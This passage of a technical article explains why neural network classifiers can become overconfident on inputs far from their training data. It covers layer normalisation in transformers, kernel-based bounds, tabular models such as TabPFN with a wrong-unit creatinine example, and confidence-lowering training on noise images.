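1. Every update has a bound that doesn't depend on α. Attention averages values computed from normalised vectors, and the feedforward part is a continuous function of a normalised vector.
2. The stream of patch i is therefore αuᵢ + sᵢ at every depth, where sᵢ stays bounded as α grows.
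3. Normalisation divides by a standard deviation that grows in proportion to α, so sᵢ disappears. The result tends to the normalised version of uᵢ alone.
4. Each part of the network thus receives vectors that approach fixed limits, so its updates approach limits too.
5. The class token's stream is a fixed vector plus updates that all converge. It converges, and so do the logits and the confidence.

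The limit exists along every ray, whereas the ReLU theorem has exceptions. If all the entries of uᵢ are equal, as for a black patch with uᵢ = 0, normalisation removes αuᵢ and the rest of the stream converges as an ordinary stream would. The difference from the limit generally shrinks like 1/α, much more slowly than in a ReLU network, where it shrinks exponentially.

The position vectors pᵢ disappear in step 3, so shuffling the patches of an enormously scaled-up image would hardly change the prediction. The updates from earlier blocks also disappear from the patches, so every block works on the raw patches as if it were the first. Some vision transformers average the patches instead of using a class token. Unless some patches are black, the limit of such a network is a linear layer applied to the normalised raw patches, and its blocks have no effect.

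The direction of the input determines the limit, which can be high or low. Suppose there are two classes and the final layer reads a stream equal to α(1, 0, −1) + (−1, 2, −1). The table shows the confidence for two values of w₁ − w₂, the difference between the classes' weight vectors.

| α | Difference (2, 0, −2) | Difference (−0.8, 2, −1.2) | Second difference, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
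| 1 | 0.921 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.637 | about 1 |
| limit | 0.993 | 0.620 | 1 |

As the input grows, the first classifier ends up more confident than it began, while the second loses confidence, although it would become certain without normalisation. No theorem determines whether a trained transformer will behave like the first or the second.

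In the original arrangement, which normalises after each addition, the first attention layer receives the unnormalised, scaled-up vectors. Its attention weights concentrate on the highest-scoring token, as in the network without normalisation. The normalisation that follows removes the scale, so the later layers work with vectors of ordinary size. The confidence again approaches a limit below 1, except perhaps when two tokens tie for the highest score.

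The detector that flags very large logits also does not work with normalisation, because scaling up an image cannot push the logits past the ceiling, and they may be of ordinary size. But the patches' residual streams still reflect the image's scale. The standard deviation that each normalisation divides by grows in proportion to α, so a detector could flag any input for which it is far above its range on held-out data.

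### What training does to the ceiling

The ceiling for a fixed network depends on its weights, so it leaves open how high training will put it. Ziomek and colleagues answered this for infinitely wide networks with at least one normalisation layer. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

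where the gradients are with respect to the weights. At infinite width the kernel stays the same throughout training. If X denotes the training inputs and y their labels, gradient descent with squared loss then leads to the prediction

Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

averaged over the random starting weights. This is a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and each training input, so it can grow without limit only if the kernel does.

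Their Theorem 3.1 is the result for networks without normalisation described earlier, and it holds because the kernel of a ReLU network grows in proportion to the size of x. Theorem 3.2 states that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C for every x. The layers after the normalisation don't receive the input's scale. A larger input increases the gradients for the layers before it, but passing back through the normalisation divides those gradients by a standard deviation that has grown just as fast. By Theorem 3.3, for any finite training set, a single bound on the average prediction holds across the whole input space.

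The bound follows in three steps. A kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), so we can write the average prediction as f(x) = w·ψ(x) for some vector w. Let n be the number of training points and λmin the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Θ(X, X), where λmin must be positive.

1. ‖ψ(x)‖² = Θ(x, x) ≤ C.
2. ‖w‖² = yᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y ≤ ‖y‖²/λmin ≤ n·max|y|²/λmin.
3. |f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖ψ(x)‖ ≤ max|y|·√(C·n/λmin).

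The paper prints n·√(C·max|y|/λmin) instead, which cannot be right in general, because doubling all the labels doubles every prediction but raises the printed bound only by a factor of √2. One counterexample is a network that begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation and is trained on a single point with label 4. Ziomek and colleagues show that Θ(x, x) equals C at every input for such a network, so λmin = C and the printed bound is √4 = 2, but the trained network predicts 4 at the training point. The error doesn't matter for most datasets, because the printed bound is larger than the correct one whenever n exceeds max|y|. Their conclusion that a finite bound exists still holds.

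The bound is a worst case and can be large. With 1,000 training points, labels of ±1 and λmin equal to C/100, the bound is 316.

The theorem also applies only to infinite width and to the average over starting weights, so a single network of ordinary width can exceed its bound. More important for classifiers, the theorem requires squared loss. With cross-entropy, a network that fits its training data can keep enlarging its logits, so training has no end point to put into the formula. No comparable theorem covers classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

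Ziomek and colleagues extend the result to GELU and to many other architectures, including ones with attention, provided the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. A pre-norm transformer doesn't quite meet this condition, because its residual stream carries the unnormalised input past that first normalisation.

### Does a bounded prediction extrapolate better?

They also tested ordinary finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on points from a sine curve, a straight line or a parabola. The outputs of the networks with layer normalisation levelled off soon beyond the range of the training data. It made little difference whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or both.

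A larger test used 45,730 proteins. The networks used nine physical and chemical features to predict a measure of structural difference. Ziomek and colleagues trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. The scores below are R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Similar proteins | Larger proteins |
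|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Normalisation clearly helped the neural networks, and the network without it made more extreme predictions. But boundedness can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost also gives bounded predictions and it did worst on the larger proteins. XGBoost adds up many decision trees, and its predictions are bounded because each tree has finitely many possible outputs.

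In a third experiment, networks predicted people's ages from photographs of faces. They were trained on people with four ethnicity labels and tested on people with a fifth, "Others". On the new group, a network with one normalisation before its first hidden layer scored 0.47, one with normalisation before every hidden layer scored 0.42, and one without any did worse. The new photographs are far from the training data in content but not in scale, so the result doesn't follow from the theorems. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct.

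### How weights can get around normalisation

The ceiling derived above holds over all inputs for one fixed set of weights. It is consistent with Proposition 3.4 in the same paper, which states that some networks with layer normalisation have no bound on their output, even if we consider only weights that minimise the training loss. The proposition takes the largest output over all inputs and all loss-minimising weights together.

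The proof inserts a normalisation layer that does almost nothing. Suppose a number z has to pass through it. The layer before it outputs the four numbers c, z, −z and −c, where c is a large constant. Their mean is 0 and their variance is (c² + z²)/2. If z is much smaller than c, the variance is nearly constant, so normalisation merely divides by a fixed number. The next layer multiplies by c/√2 to undo the division and recovers

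z / √(1 + (z/c)²).

With c = 1,000, an input of z = 10 becomes 9.9995, so the normalisation would make almost no difference on the training data. An input of 1,000 becomes 707, and an input of one million becomes 999.9995. The output always levels off at c, but we can make c as large as we like without appreciably changing the training loss, and as c goes to infinity the normalisation has no effect.

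If z is a logit gap, such a network behaves like an ordinary ReLU classifier over any range we choose. A normalisation layer therefore does not guarantee small logits. The bound in Theorem 3.3 comes from the initial weights and gradient descent, which at infinite width do not lead to weights like these.

### Transformers that learn from examples in their input

Naim and colleagues tested transformers beyond their training range. Their models had 12 layers and width 256, and learned to do regression *in context*, which means the input lists several points on a curve and the model predicts the curve's height at a new point without any change to its weights. In training, the curves were polynomials, and both their coefficients and the points lay between −1 and 1.

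As the inputs grew beyond that range, the predictions levelled off at two fixed values, whatever curve the examples followed. The argument for image patches explains why, at least if the model embeds the new point x linearly. The residual stream at that position is xu plus bounded terms, and the examples can affect only the bounded terms. When x is large in magnitude, the final normalisation makes those terms negligible, leaving the normalised version of u for positive x and of −u for negative x. The prediction therefore has one limit on each side, and neither depends on the examples.

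Attention contributes to this. Naim and colleagues calculated an effective number of tokens that the new point draws on, which equals the full number when all the attention weights are equal and 1 when a single token has all the weight. In the first layer, this number fell to about 1.8 when they drew the new point from a range nine times as wide as in training.

Widening the range of the coefficients instead raised the mean squared error for straight lines from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.62 at three times the training range and 27.1 at ten times. Ordinary least squares would have stayed exact. Removing the ceiling by training a model without the final normalisation didn't help, as the error was 36.0 at ten times the range.

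These models predict numbers rather than classes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure confidence. If a classifier of the same design, such as the tabular model TabPFN, failed in a comparable way, its class probabilities would no longer depend on the labelled examples.

### Limiting how fast the output changes

Another approach is to limit how much the output can change when the input changes. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents a transformer designed to have such a constant.

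Ordinary attention has no limit on how much a small change in its input can change its output. When a token's vector is zero, its attention scores are all zero, so its weights are equal whatever the other tokens are. A small change to that vector then shifts the weights by an amount that depends on how spread out the other tokens are, which has no limit. Ye and colleagues replace the inner product of query and key with minus the squared distance between them, divided by a factor that depends on the size of the input. They report better calibration and uncertainty estimates than other methods that run a single network once. In their main tests, they trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used images of house numbers or the other CIFAR set as unfamiliar data, so all the unfamiliar images were far from the training images in content.

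A Lipschitz constant does very little to protect against inputs that are far in scale. Every ReLU network has one, and Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to them all. The constant limits how fast the logit gap can grow but does not stop it from growing.

The constants that Ye and colleagues prove are also very large. For layer normalisation they obtain max|γ|·d/√ε, which is about 240,000 with γ = 1, width d = 768 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Each of their layers contains two normalisations, whose constants multiply, so the constant is at least 6 × 10¹⁰ for one layer and exceeds 10¹²⁹ for twelve. A more careful calculation removes the factor d but still leaves 10⁵ per layer. If the method makes predictions more cautious in practice, these guarantees are too weak to explain why.

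### Why text needs another definition of "far"

A language model looks up each token's vector in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. With 50,000 entries and inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. That is too many to check, but it is a finite number, so the model's confidence over them has a maximum below 1. Multiplying a token's vector by 1,000 gives a vector that no text produces. Writing 5,000,000 in place of 50 changes which tokens appear and perhaps how many, but it doesn't scale any vector.

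Making an input longer is the closest substitute for scaling it up, but it can lower confidence rather than raise it. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs transformers that decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, or whether it starts with a one. They are right at every tested length up to 1,000. Without layer normalisation, their cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer. For a classifier that is always right, this means that confidence falls towards 0.5. The cause is that attention averages over the whole string, so each symbol has less influence in a longer string. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 magnifies the small remaining difference back to a fixed size, which makes the cross-entropy independent of length. With a positive ε, the cross-entropy still rises with length, but less than it does without normalisation.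 Normalisation therefore keeps these networks more confident on long inputs, although it limits confidence on scaled-up ones.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved a result closer to the original theorem. They fix the beginning of a text and its last token and allow any text in between, up to a given length. Their algorithm computes a number W such that changing the text in between can't change any logit by more than W. If W is less than half the gap between the two largest logits for one such text, the model's most probable next token is the same for all of them, because the largest logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W.

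The same calculation gives a lower bound on confidence, since inserting text shrinks every gap by at most 2W. With two possible outputs, an initial gap of 10 and W = 2, the gap stays at least 6 and the confidence at least 0.9975 whatever text is inserted, including nonsense. For a particular model and opening text, this would prove high confidence on a vast number of inputs unlike anything in the training data.

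Unlike the ReLU theorem, the result guarantees nothing about a particular model until someone has run the algorithm on it, and the algorithm may return "inconclusive". Stambler and colleagues ran it on a trained one-layer transformer with fixed texts of up to 500 tokens, and limited the insertions to reorderings of a given string. They say the bounds are too loose to be useful for deeper models. No theorem establishes that the language models people use must have high confidence, or must have low confidence, on text unlike their training data.

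## What does the result mean for tabular data?

The theorem applies better to tables than to images, because pixels have a maximum value and columns of incomes, laboratory results or elapsed times usually don't. A single wrong entry can raise a ReLU classifier's confidence to nearly 100%. Capping the values in each column prevents this, and tree ensembles never have the problem. TabPFN, a widely used transformer for tables, also limits its inputs, but the evaluations published in 2026 provide little evidence about its confidence when an entry is wildly wrong.

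### One column is enough

In Ulmer and Cinà's version of the theorem, one feature, d, grows while the others stay fixed. By their Lemma 2, the input still ends up in one linear region, where the slope of each class's logit is its entry in column d of V. By their Proposition 2, the confidence tends to 1 if V has no zeros and column d has no repeated entries, although, as before, it is enough for one class to have a larger slope than every other class.

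The proposition also requires the feature to start at a nonzero value, a condition the paper leaves out, because multiplying 0 by a large number still gives 0. Standardised columns have mean 0, and software often fills missing entries with the mean, so exact zeros are common.

We can also work out which class the network becomes confident in. As in the earlier argument for GELU, the biases and everything else that stays fixed stop mattering as the feature grows, so the final slopes are the logits that the same network without biases gives to an input with 1 in column d and 0 elsewhere. If one class has the largest of these logits, the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%, whatever the row's other columns contain. Anyone with the weights can find this class by evaluating the network without biases twice per column, once for very large positive values and once for very large negative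 ones.

### A creatinine value in the wrong unit

Doctors measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to check the kidneys. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so a normal result of 1.0 becomes 88.4 if someone enters it in the wrong unit.

Suppose a network predicts whether a hospital patient will die, and its training data have a mean creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 0.8. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It turns 1.0 into −0.25 and 88.4 into 109. Let c and a be the standardised creatinine and age, and let the logit for death minus the logit for survival be

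0.6 ReLU(c − 0.5) + 0.5 ReLU(a + 1) − 2.5.

For a patient of average age, a is 0 and the network gives these probabilities:

| Creatinine entered | Standardised | Logit difference | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.25 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.7 | 0.154 |
| 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| 8.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 0.943 |
| 88.4 | 109 | 63.1 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁸ |

The network gives death a probability of at least 99.9% when creatinine is about 13.5 mg/dL or higher. At 88.4 mg/dL, age has little effect, with a logit difference of 63.1 at average age and 64.1 for a patient two standard deviations older. Removing the biases and setting c = 1 and a = 0 gives a difference of 0.6, which confirms that the network predicts death for every patient once creatinine is high enough. With c = −1 the difference is 0, so confidence levels off as creatinine falls, at 0.881 for a patient of average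 age.

The reverse mistake produces a much less extreme value. If the training data record creatinine in µmol/L and someone enters 1.0, the standardised value is about −1.5. The theorem doesn't apply, and a limit on the logits would probably not catch the error. Comparing the entry with the lowest creatinine in the training data would be a better check.

### The experiment behind the theory

Ulmer and Cinà were trying to explain an earlier experiment. In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained classifiers to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. The MIMIC-III dataset had 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital after filtering, and the eICU dataset had 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. About 13% of the stays in each dataset ended in death. For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose,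 they calculated six statistics over each of seven time windows, which gave 588 columns.

They then picked one column at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set. They repeated this for 100 columns and checked whether each classifier's uncertainty separated the altered records from the genuine ones. For most methods, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Dropout, ordinary ensembles, temperature scaling and replacing the network with logistic regression did not prevent this. The logit in logistic regression is linear in every column, so it grows in the same way.

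An autoencoder and a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, which both model the inputs instead of the labels, did better. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error marks a strange record. Among the classifiers, the anchored ensemble did comparatively well, as did Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a normal distribution for each weight. But Bayes-by-Backprop was poor at its main task of predicting deaths, with an AUROC of 0.628 on MIMIC-III against 0.847 for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions for strange records varied between samples of its weights mostly because it had underfitted the data.

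The test may understate the effect of a real typing error. A reading from the first tenth of the period falls in four of the seven windows. If that reading is far too large, it changes the maximum, mean, standard deviation and skew of all four windows, so 16 columns become extreme at once.

Ulmer and colleagues also removed groups of patients from the training data, including newborns, emergency admissions and people with epilepsy, and tested whether the models could later identify these patients as unfamiliar. Every method, including the two that model the inputs, failed on every group except the newborns. These failures need a different explanation, because such patients can have unusual combinations of ordinary values. They still matter in practice, because for emergency admissions the uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing, while the AUROC for predicting deaths fell to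 between 0.71 and 0.74.

### When time is the growing column

Elapsed time can be large without being an error, while other inputs, such as a brain scan, stay fixed. In this case, by Corollary 1 of Hoffmann and Klein's *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, the confidence tends to 1 for almost every input if no region's V has two identical rows.

That condition is too weak, because the rows have to differ in the columns that grow. A network with logits x₁ and x₁ + x₂ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ. But the gap between the logits is x₂, so the confidence doesn't change as x₁ grows.

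Hoffmann and Klein extend the result to *meta-learners*, which adapt to a new patient without retraining. In their meta-learner, one network turns each of the patient's earlier scans, with its date and diagnosis, into a matrix of weights. The average of these matrices, W, becomes the last layer of a second network, which receives the new scan and its date. W is fixed for a given history, so the second network is an ordinary ReLU network, and its confidence approaches 100% as the new scan's date gets later.

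A patient's history can change the winning class, although the paper says it changes only where the linear regions lie and how soon the confidence approaches its limit. Far enough in the future, the hidden features grow in the same direction u for every patient, but the slopes of the logits are Wu, and W depends on the patient's history. An ordinary network has the same W for every patient, so it generally ends up predicting the same class for all of them.

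To reduce the confidence, Hoffmann and Klein used a last-layer Gaussian approximation for W. They first tested it on artificial scans with ten disease stages, training on about 15 months of data and testing on roughly four years either side. Accuracy fell from 78% within the training period to 14% outside it. Outside the training period, the expected calibration error was 0.64 with fixed weights and 0.39 with the approximation. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than this error, so average confidence there was at most about 0.78 with fixed weights and 0.53 with the approximation. The fixed-weight model was far too confident, but many of its predictions were less than certain.

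The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors of the class probabilities, was 1.44 with fixed weights and 1.15 with the approximation. Lower is better, so the approximation helped, but giving each of the ten stages a probability of 0.1 would have been better still, with a score of 0.90.

The real data came from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease and had three classes: healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's. The training set had 942 observations from 2005–2008. The later test sets had 92 observations from 2016–2022 and 11 from 2023–2025. The table reports macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results across classes. A perfect score is 100%.

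| Model | Calibration error, 2016–2022 | Calibration error, 2023–2025 | Macro-F1, 2016–2022 | Macro-F1, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.52 | 0.55 | 6.03% | 5.56% |
| Ordinary network with approximation | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5.89% | 6.06% |
| Meta-learner | 0.22 | 0.28 | 27.10% | 25.93% |
| Meta-learner with approximation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 27.10% | 25.93% |

The approximation lowered the calibration error in all four comparisons, but the evidence is thin. The error for the last period comes from sorting 11 predictions into 15 bins. Hoffmann and Klein also used a small amount of data from outside the training period to choose the prior variance.

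The meta-learner's apparent advantage in accuracy is also doubtful. A classifier that put every observation in one class would score 27.10% if it was right about 63 of 92, and 25.93% if it was right about 7 of 11. The meta-learner's scores match these to the last digit, so it probably also put every observation in one class. Hoffmann and Klein compared the results for 2005–2008 with a classifier that always picks the most common class, but didn't do so for the later periods.

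The ordinary network's score of 5.56% is possible only if it classified exactly one of the 11 observations correctly. Given its calibration error, its average confidence was at most about 0.65. Confidence that low is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that predictions reach their limit within a few years, at least if that limit is a confidence of 1.

### Columns that can't grow

A network usually receives a categorical column, such as blood group, as several columns of zeros and ones. These values can't grow beyond one. Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete features to future work. The more likely problem is a category missing from the training data, which is far from that data in content rather than in numerical size. If the software instead numbers the categories, a wrong code can be very large, and the network treats it like any other large number.

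Preprocessing can also limit the values in a numerical column. The table shows the creatinine value of 88.4 after each of four treatments, with the same network weights each time. The logarithm is assumed to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Treatment | Value the network receives | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise | 109 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Take the logarithm, then standardise | 8.96 | 0.956 |
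| Cap at a training maximum of 10 mg/dL, then standardise | 11 | 0.987 |
| Standardise, then cap at 3 | 3 | 0.378 |

Taking logarithms slows the growth but doesn't stop it. A cap stops it, but the confidence at the cap may already be high. A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the training values. Everything above the training maximum gets the top rank, so the transform works like a cap at that maximum. The lower cap reduces the classifier's confidence here, but it would also hide real differences between seriously ill patients.

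Decision trees have a similar limit built in. A tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, and training puts the thresholds between values that occur in the data. If the highest threshold for creatinine is 8, the tree treats 9, 88.4 and a million alike. The output of a forest or a boosted ensemble is therefore constant beyond its outermost split. Its confidence can't rise there, but it may already be high. If 95% of the training patients above the last threshold died, a forest might predict a probability of death of about 0.95 for the wrong-unit value.

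This constancy is a serious weakness when the trend does continue. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tables whose target is the exact result of a calculation, and held out the rows with the largest results. Four tree ensembles, which can't predict above the largest training target, got between 0.0% and 0.2% of these answers right.

### What TabPFN does with an extreme value

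TabPFN is pretrained on synthetic tables. For a new table, the user supplies the labelled rows and the rows to classify, called *queries*, and the model returns class probabilities without changing its weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this in *TabPFN* as approximate Bayesian prediction, in which the roughly 130 million synthetic tables used to train version 2 define the prior. Such a model could learn to be uncertain about extreme queries, but only if its training included enough of them.

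The company behind it, Prior Labs, has changed how the model handles large values. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), from May, that version averages several predictions based on different treatments of the columns, including quantile transforms and a soft clip that flattens large values gradually. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from September, drops the quantile transforms and encodes each number in three ways:

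- its standardised value, clipped at ±100;
- sines and cosines of the standardised value;
- its rank among the training rows, from 0 to 1.

The wrong-unit creatinine value of 109 would become 100 and have the top rank. Any larger value would give the same encoding, so the confidence can't change beyond that point, and Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. But clipping at 100 standard deviations still leaves room for overconfidence, since the small network in the example was 99.9% certain at about 15.

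TabPFN-3.5 also combines three columns into each vector and then applies layer normalisation. If one column has the value 100 and the other two are near 1, the large value may dominate the vector, and normalisation would then shrink the contribution of the other two. One wrong entry could therefore hide correct ones, depending on the model's learned weights.

Both versions calculate class probabilities from the labels of the training rows. Attention gives each row a weight, and the probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label, averaged over several sets of weights. If three rows labelled "died", "survived" and "died" have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of death is 0.8. If all rows had equal weight, the predicted probabilities would match the class frequencies in the training data, which is the cautious prediction that Kang and colleagues describe. If nearly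 all the weight goes to rows of one class, the confidence is close to 1. The design allows either outcome for an extreme query.

A quick experiment could settle this by multiplying one entry of a query by 10, 100 and 1,000 and recording the model's confidence each time. Published results of such a test on TabPFN are hard to find.

### What the 2026 evaluations measured

For classification, most of the evidence is about accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models, including four versions of TabPFN, on people unlike those in the training rows. In one task, the models predicted who would vote in the American South using data from other regions. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the dataset. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it would be the same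 if every prediction were far too confident. The paper's comparison of training methods is unreliable because it lists TabPFN among the models pretrained on real data, whereas Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic tables.

Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on tables whose test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Carefully tuned conventional networks still did best on these tables overall, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other models on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

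For regression, Cheng and colleagues found that TabPFN-2.5 followed trends beyond the training range but rarely gave the exact answer. With 128 rows per table, it got 39.5% of answers right when they chose the test rows at random, and 7.8% when they held out the rows with the largest outputs. Its median R² on the held-out rows was still 0.76. In 82.3% of those rows, every main input was within its training range, so the experiment mainly tests large outputs rather than extreme inputs.

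*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined the same version of TabPFN in regression. It compared TabPFN's 95% prediction intervals with those of a Gaussian process, using a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower is better. Which model did better depended on the function. With ten inputs, 400 training points and little noise, TabPFN scored 0.500 against the Gaussian process's 1.588 on one standard test function, but 0.469 against 0.033 on another. The experiments varied the noise, the number of points and the number of inputs, but not how extreme the queries were.

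The closest evidence on classification confidence is in Hu and Ghelichi's *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026). They tested TabPFN-2 on artificial tasks with known class probabilities, and made the tasks harder by adding noise and irrelevant columns and by distorting the shape of the data. In their largest experiment, with 6,667 labelled rows, the average difference between the model's confidence and the true probability of the class it chose was 0.022 on the three easiest difficulty levels and 0.244 on the three hardest. TabPFN's confidence can therefore be badly wrong even when no entry in the table is extreme.

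## Why do image and text classifiers often lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

Image and text classifiers often lose confidence on an unfamiliar input because it lacks the features they learned to detect. The activations in the last hidden layer are then smaller, or form an unusual combination, and the logits are closer together. The scaling theorem instead concerns activations that grow because the input grows, which pixel values prevent by having a maximum. But average confidence on unfamiliar pictures is often still above 0.7, and a deliberate search usually finds unfamiliar pictures with confidence near 1.

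### What a limit on pixel values rules out

The theorem guarantees near-certainty only when an input is multiplied by more than some factor, and for most images that factor is too large to produce a valid image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 can be multiplied by at most 2, and one whose brightest pixel is 1 cannot be scaled up at all. Many programs subtract the average pixel value first, so scaling changes the contrast instead of the brightness, but the values still have a limit.

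The limit rules out only this route to high confidence. Ordinary networks were still almost certain about the scaled-up noise after Hein and colleagues clipped it back to the valid range. But clipping changes the image. At the median scaling factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed 1 and become exactly 1, so the network receives a nearly white picture with scattered darker specks. For the house-number network, with a median factor of 28.1, the share is about 96%. The test therefore shows that ordinary networks can be almost certain about one odd kind of valid image.

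### Confidence on noise and on other pictures

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence without any scaling. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing every pixel at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. They also made *optimised noise* by changing each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence as much as possible. The table gives the average confidence of four ordinarily trained networks.

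| Training set | Its own test images | Other datasets | Noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Every network was less confident on all other datasets, and on noise, than on its own test images. The digit network's highest average confidence on another dataset was 0.821, on handwritten letters, some of which look like digits. But most of the averages on unfamiliar inputs are far above the confidence of a uniform prediction, which is 0.1 for the ten-class networks and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. A system that used the CIFAR-10 network and handed over cases with confidence below 0.8 would still keep many of the noise images.

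The last column shows that the network assigns confidence near 1 to many unfamiliar images within the valid range. To a person, optimised noise looks no more like a digit or a photograph than the noise it came from. Confidence is therefore usually low on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has chosen for their effect on the network, but this does not hold for every image.

### Training for low confidence on noise

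Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that lower confidence. The simpler one, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images. For these images, the loss is the logarithm of the confidence, which is lowest when all K classes have probability 1/K.

CEDA penalises confidence only at the noise images that it happens to draw. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), described earlier, instead penalises the most confident version that it can find near each one in 40 gradient steps. The optimised noise in the tests took 200 steps, so it was harder than anything in training. These are the average confidences for CIFAR-10:

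| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarially altered test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Neither method reduced accuracy. The result on plain noise is unsurprising, since both methods trained on the same kind of noise. The gain on house numbers is more interesting because no house numbers appeared in training. But both methods made little difference on classrooms or CIFAR-100, whose images have much the same structure as CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained to recognize that noise belongs to no class evidently doesn't learn to treat photographs of classrooms the same way.

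ACET also lowered average confidence on adversarially altered photographs to 0.633, but the AUROC for distinguishing them from genuine photographs was only 0.512, barely better than guessing.

ACET's effect on scaled-up inputs was largely separate from its effect on valid images. For CIFAR-100, it did not change the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence outside the valid range. But among images clipped to that range, it reduced the share with confidence above 95% from 99.8% to zero.

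The same share also fell to zero for digits, but that result is weaker evidence. At the digit network's factor of 3 × 10¹⁵, clipping turns almost every noise image into the same all-white picture, so the test mostly repeats one image. The share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and still 50.2% for house numbers.

### Why sketches with two features mislead

People often illustrate overconfidence with a two-feature classifier that becomes more confident in nearly every direction away from the data. Pearce and colleagues asked why image networks do better than this example suggests. In published tests on unfamiliar images, the AUROC of an ordinary network's confidence or entropy ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

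The theorem concerns inputs made by magnifying a training example, which is the obvious way to get far from the data when there are only two features. Unfamiliar images are almost never magnified training images. A network with two inputs also has little to extract from them, so its last hidden layer is a simple transformation of the input. A deep image network instead reduces thousands of pixel values to features that help separate its classes, and discards much of the rest.

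We can see how these features determine the confidence by writing the logit of class k, without its bias, as

wₖ·φ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖φ‖ cos θₖ,

where φ is the output of the last hidden layer, wₖ is the class's weight vector and θₖ is the angle between them. The length ‖φ‖ measures how strongly the input activates the learned features. The largest cosine, c, measures how closely their combination resembles that of a known class. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks have weight vectors of similar length that point in roughly evenly spread directions. With vectors of length 1 and some further simplification, they get

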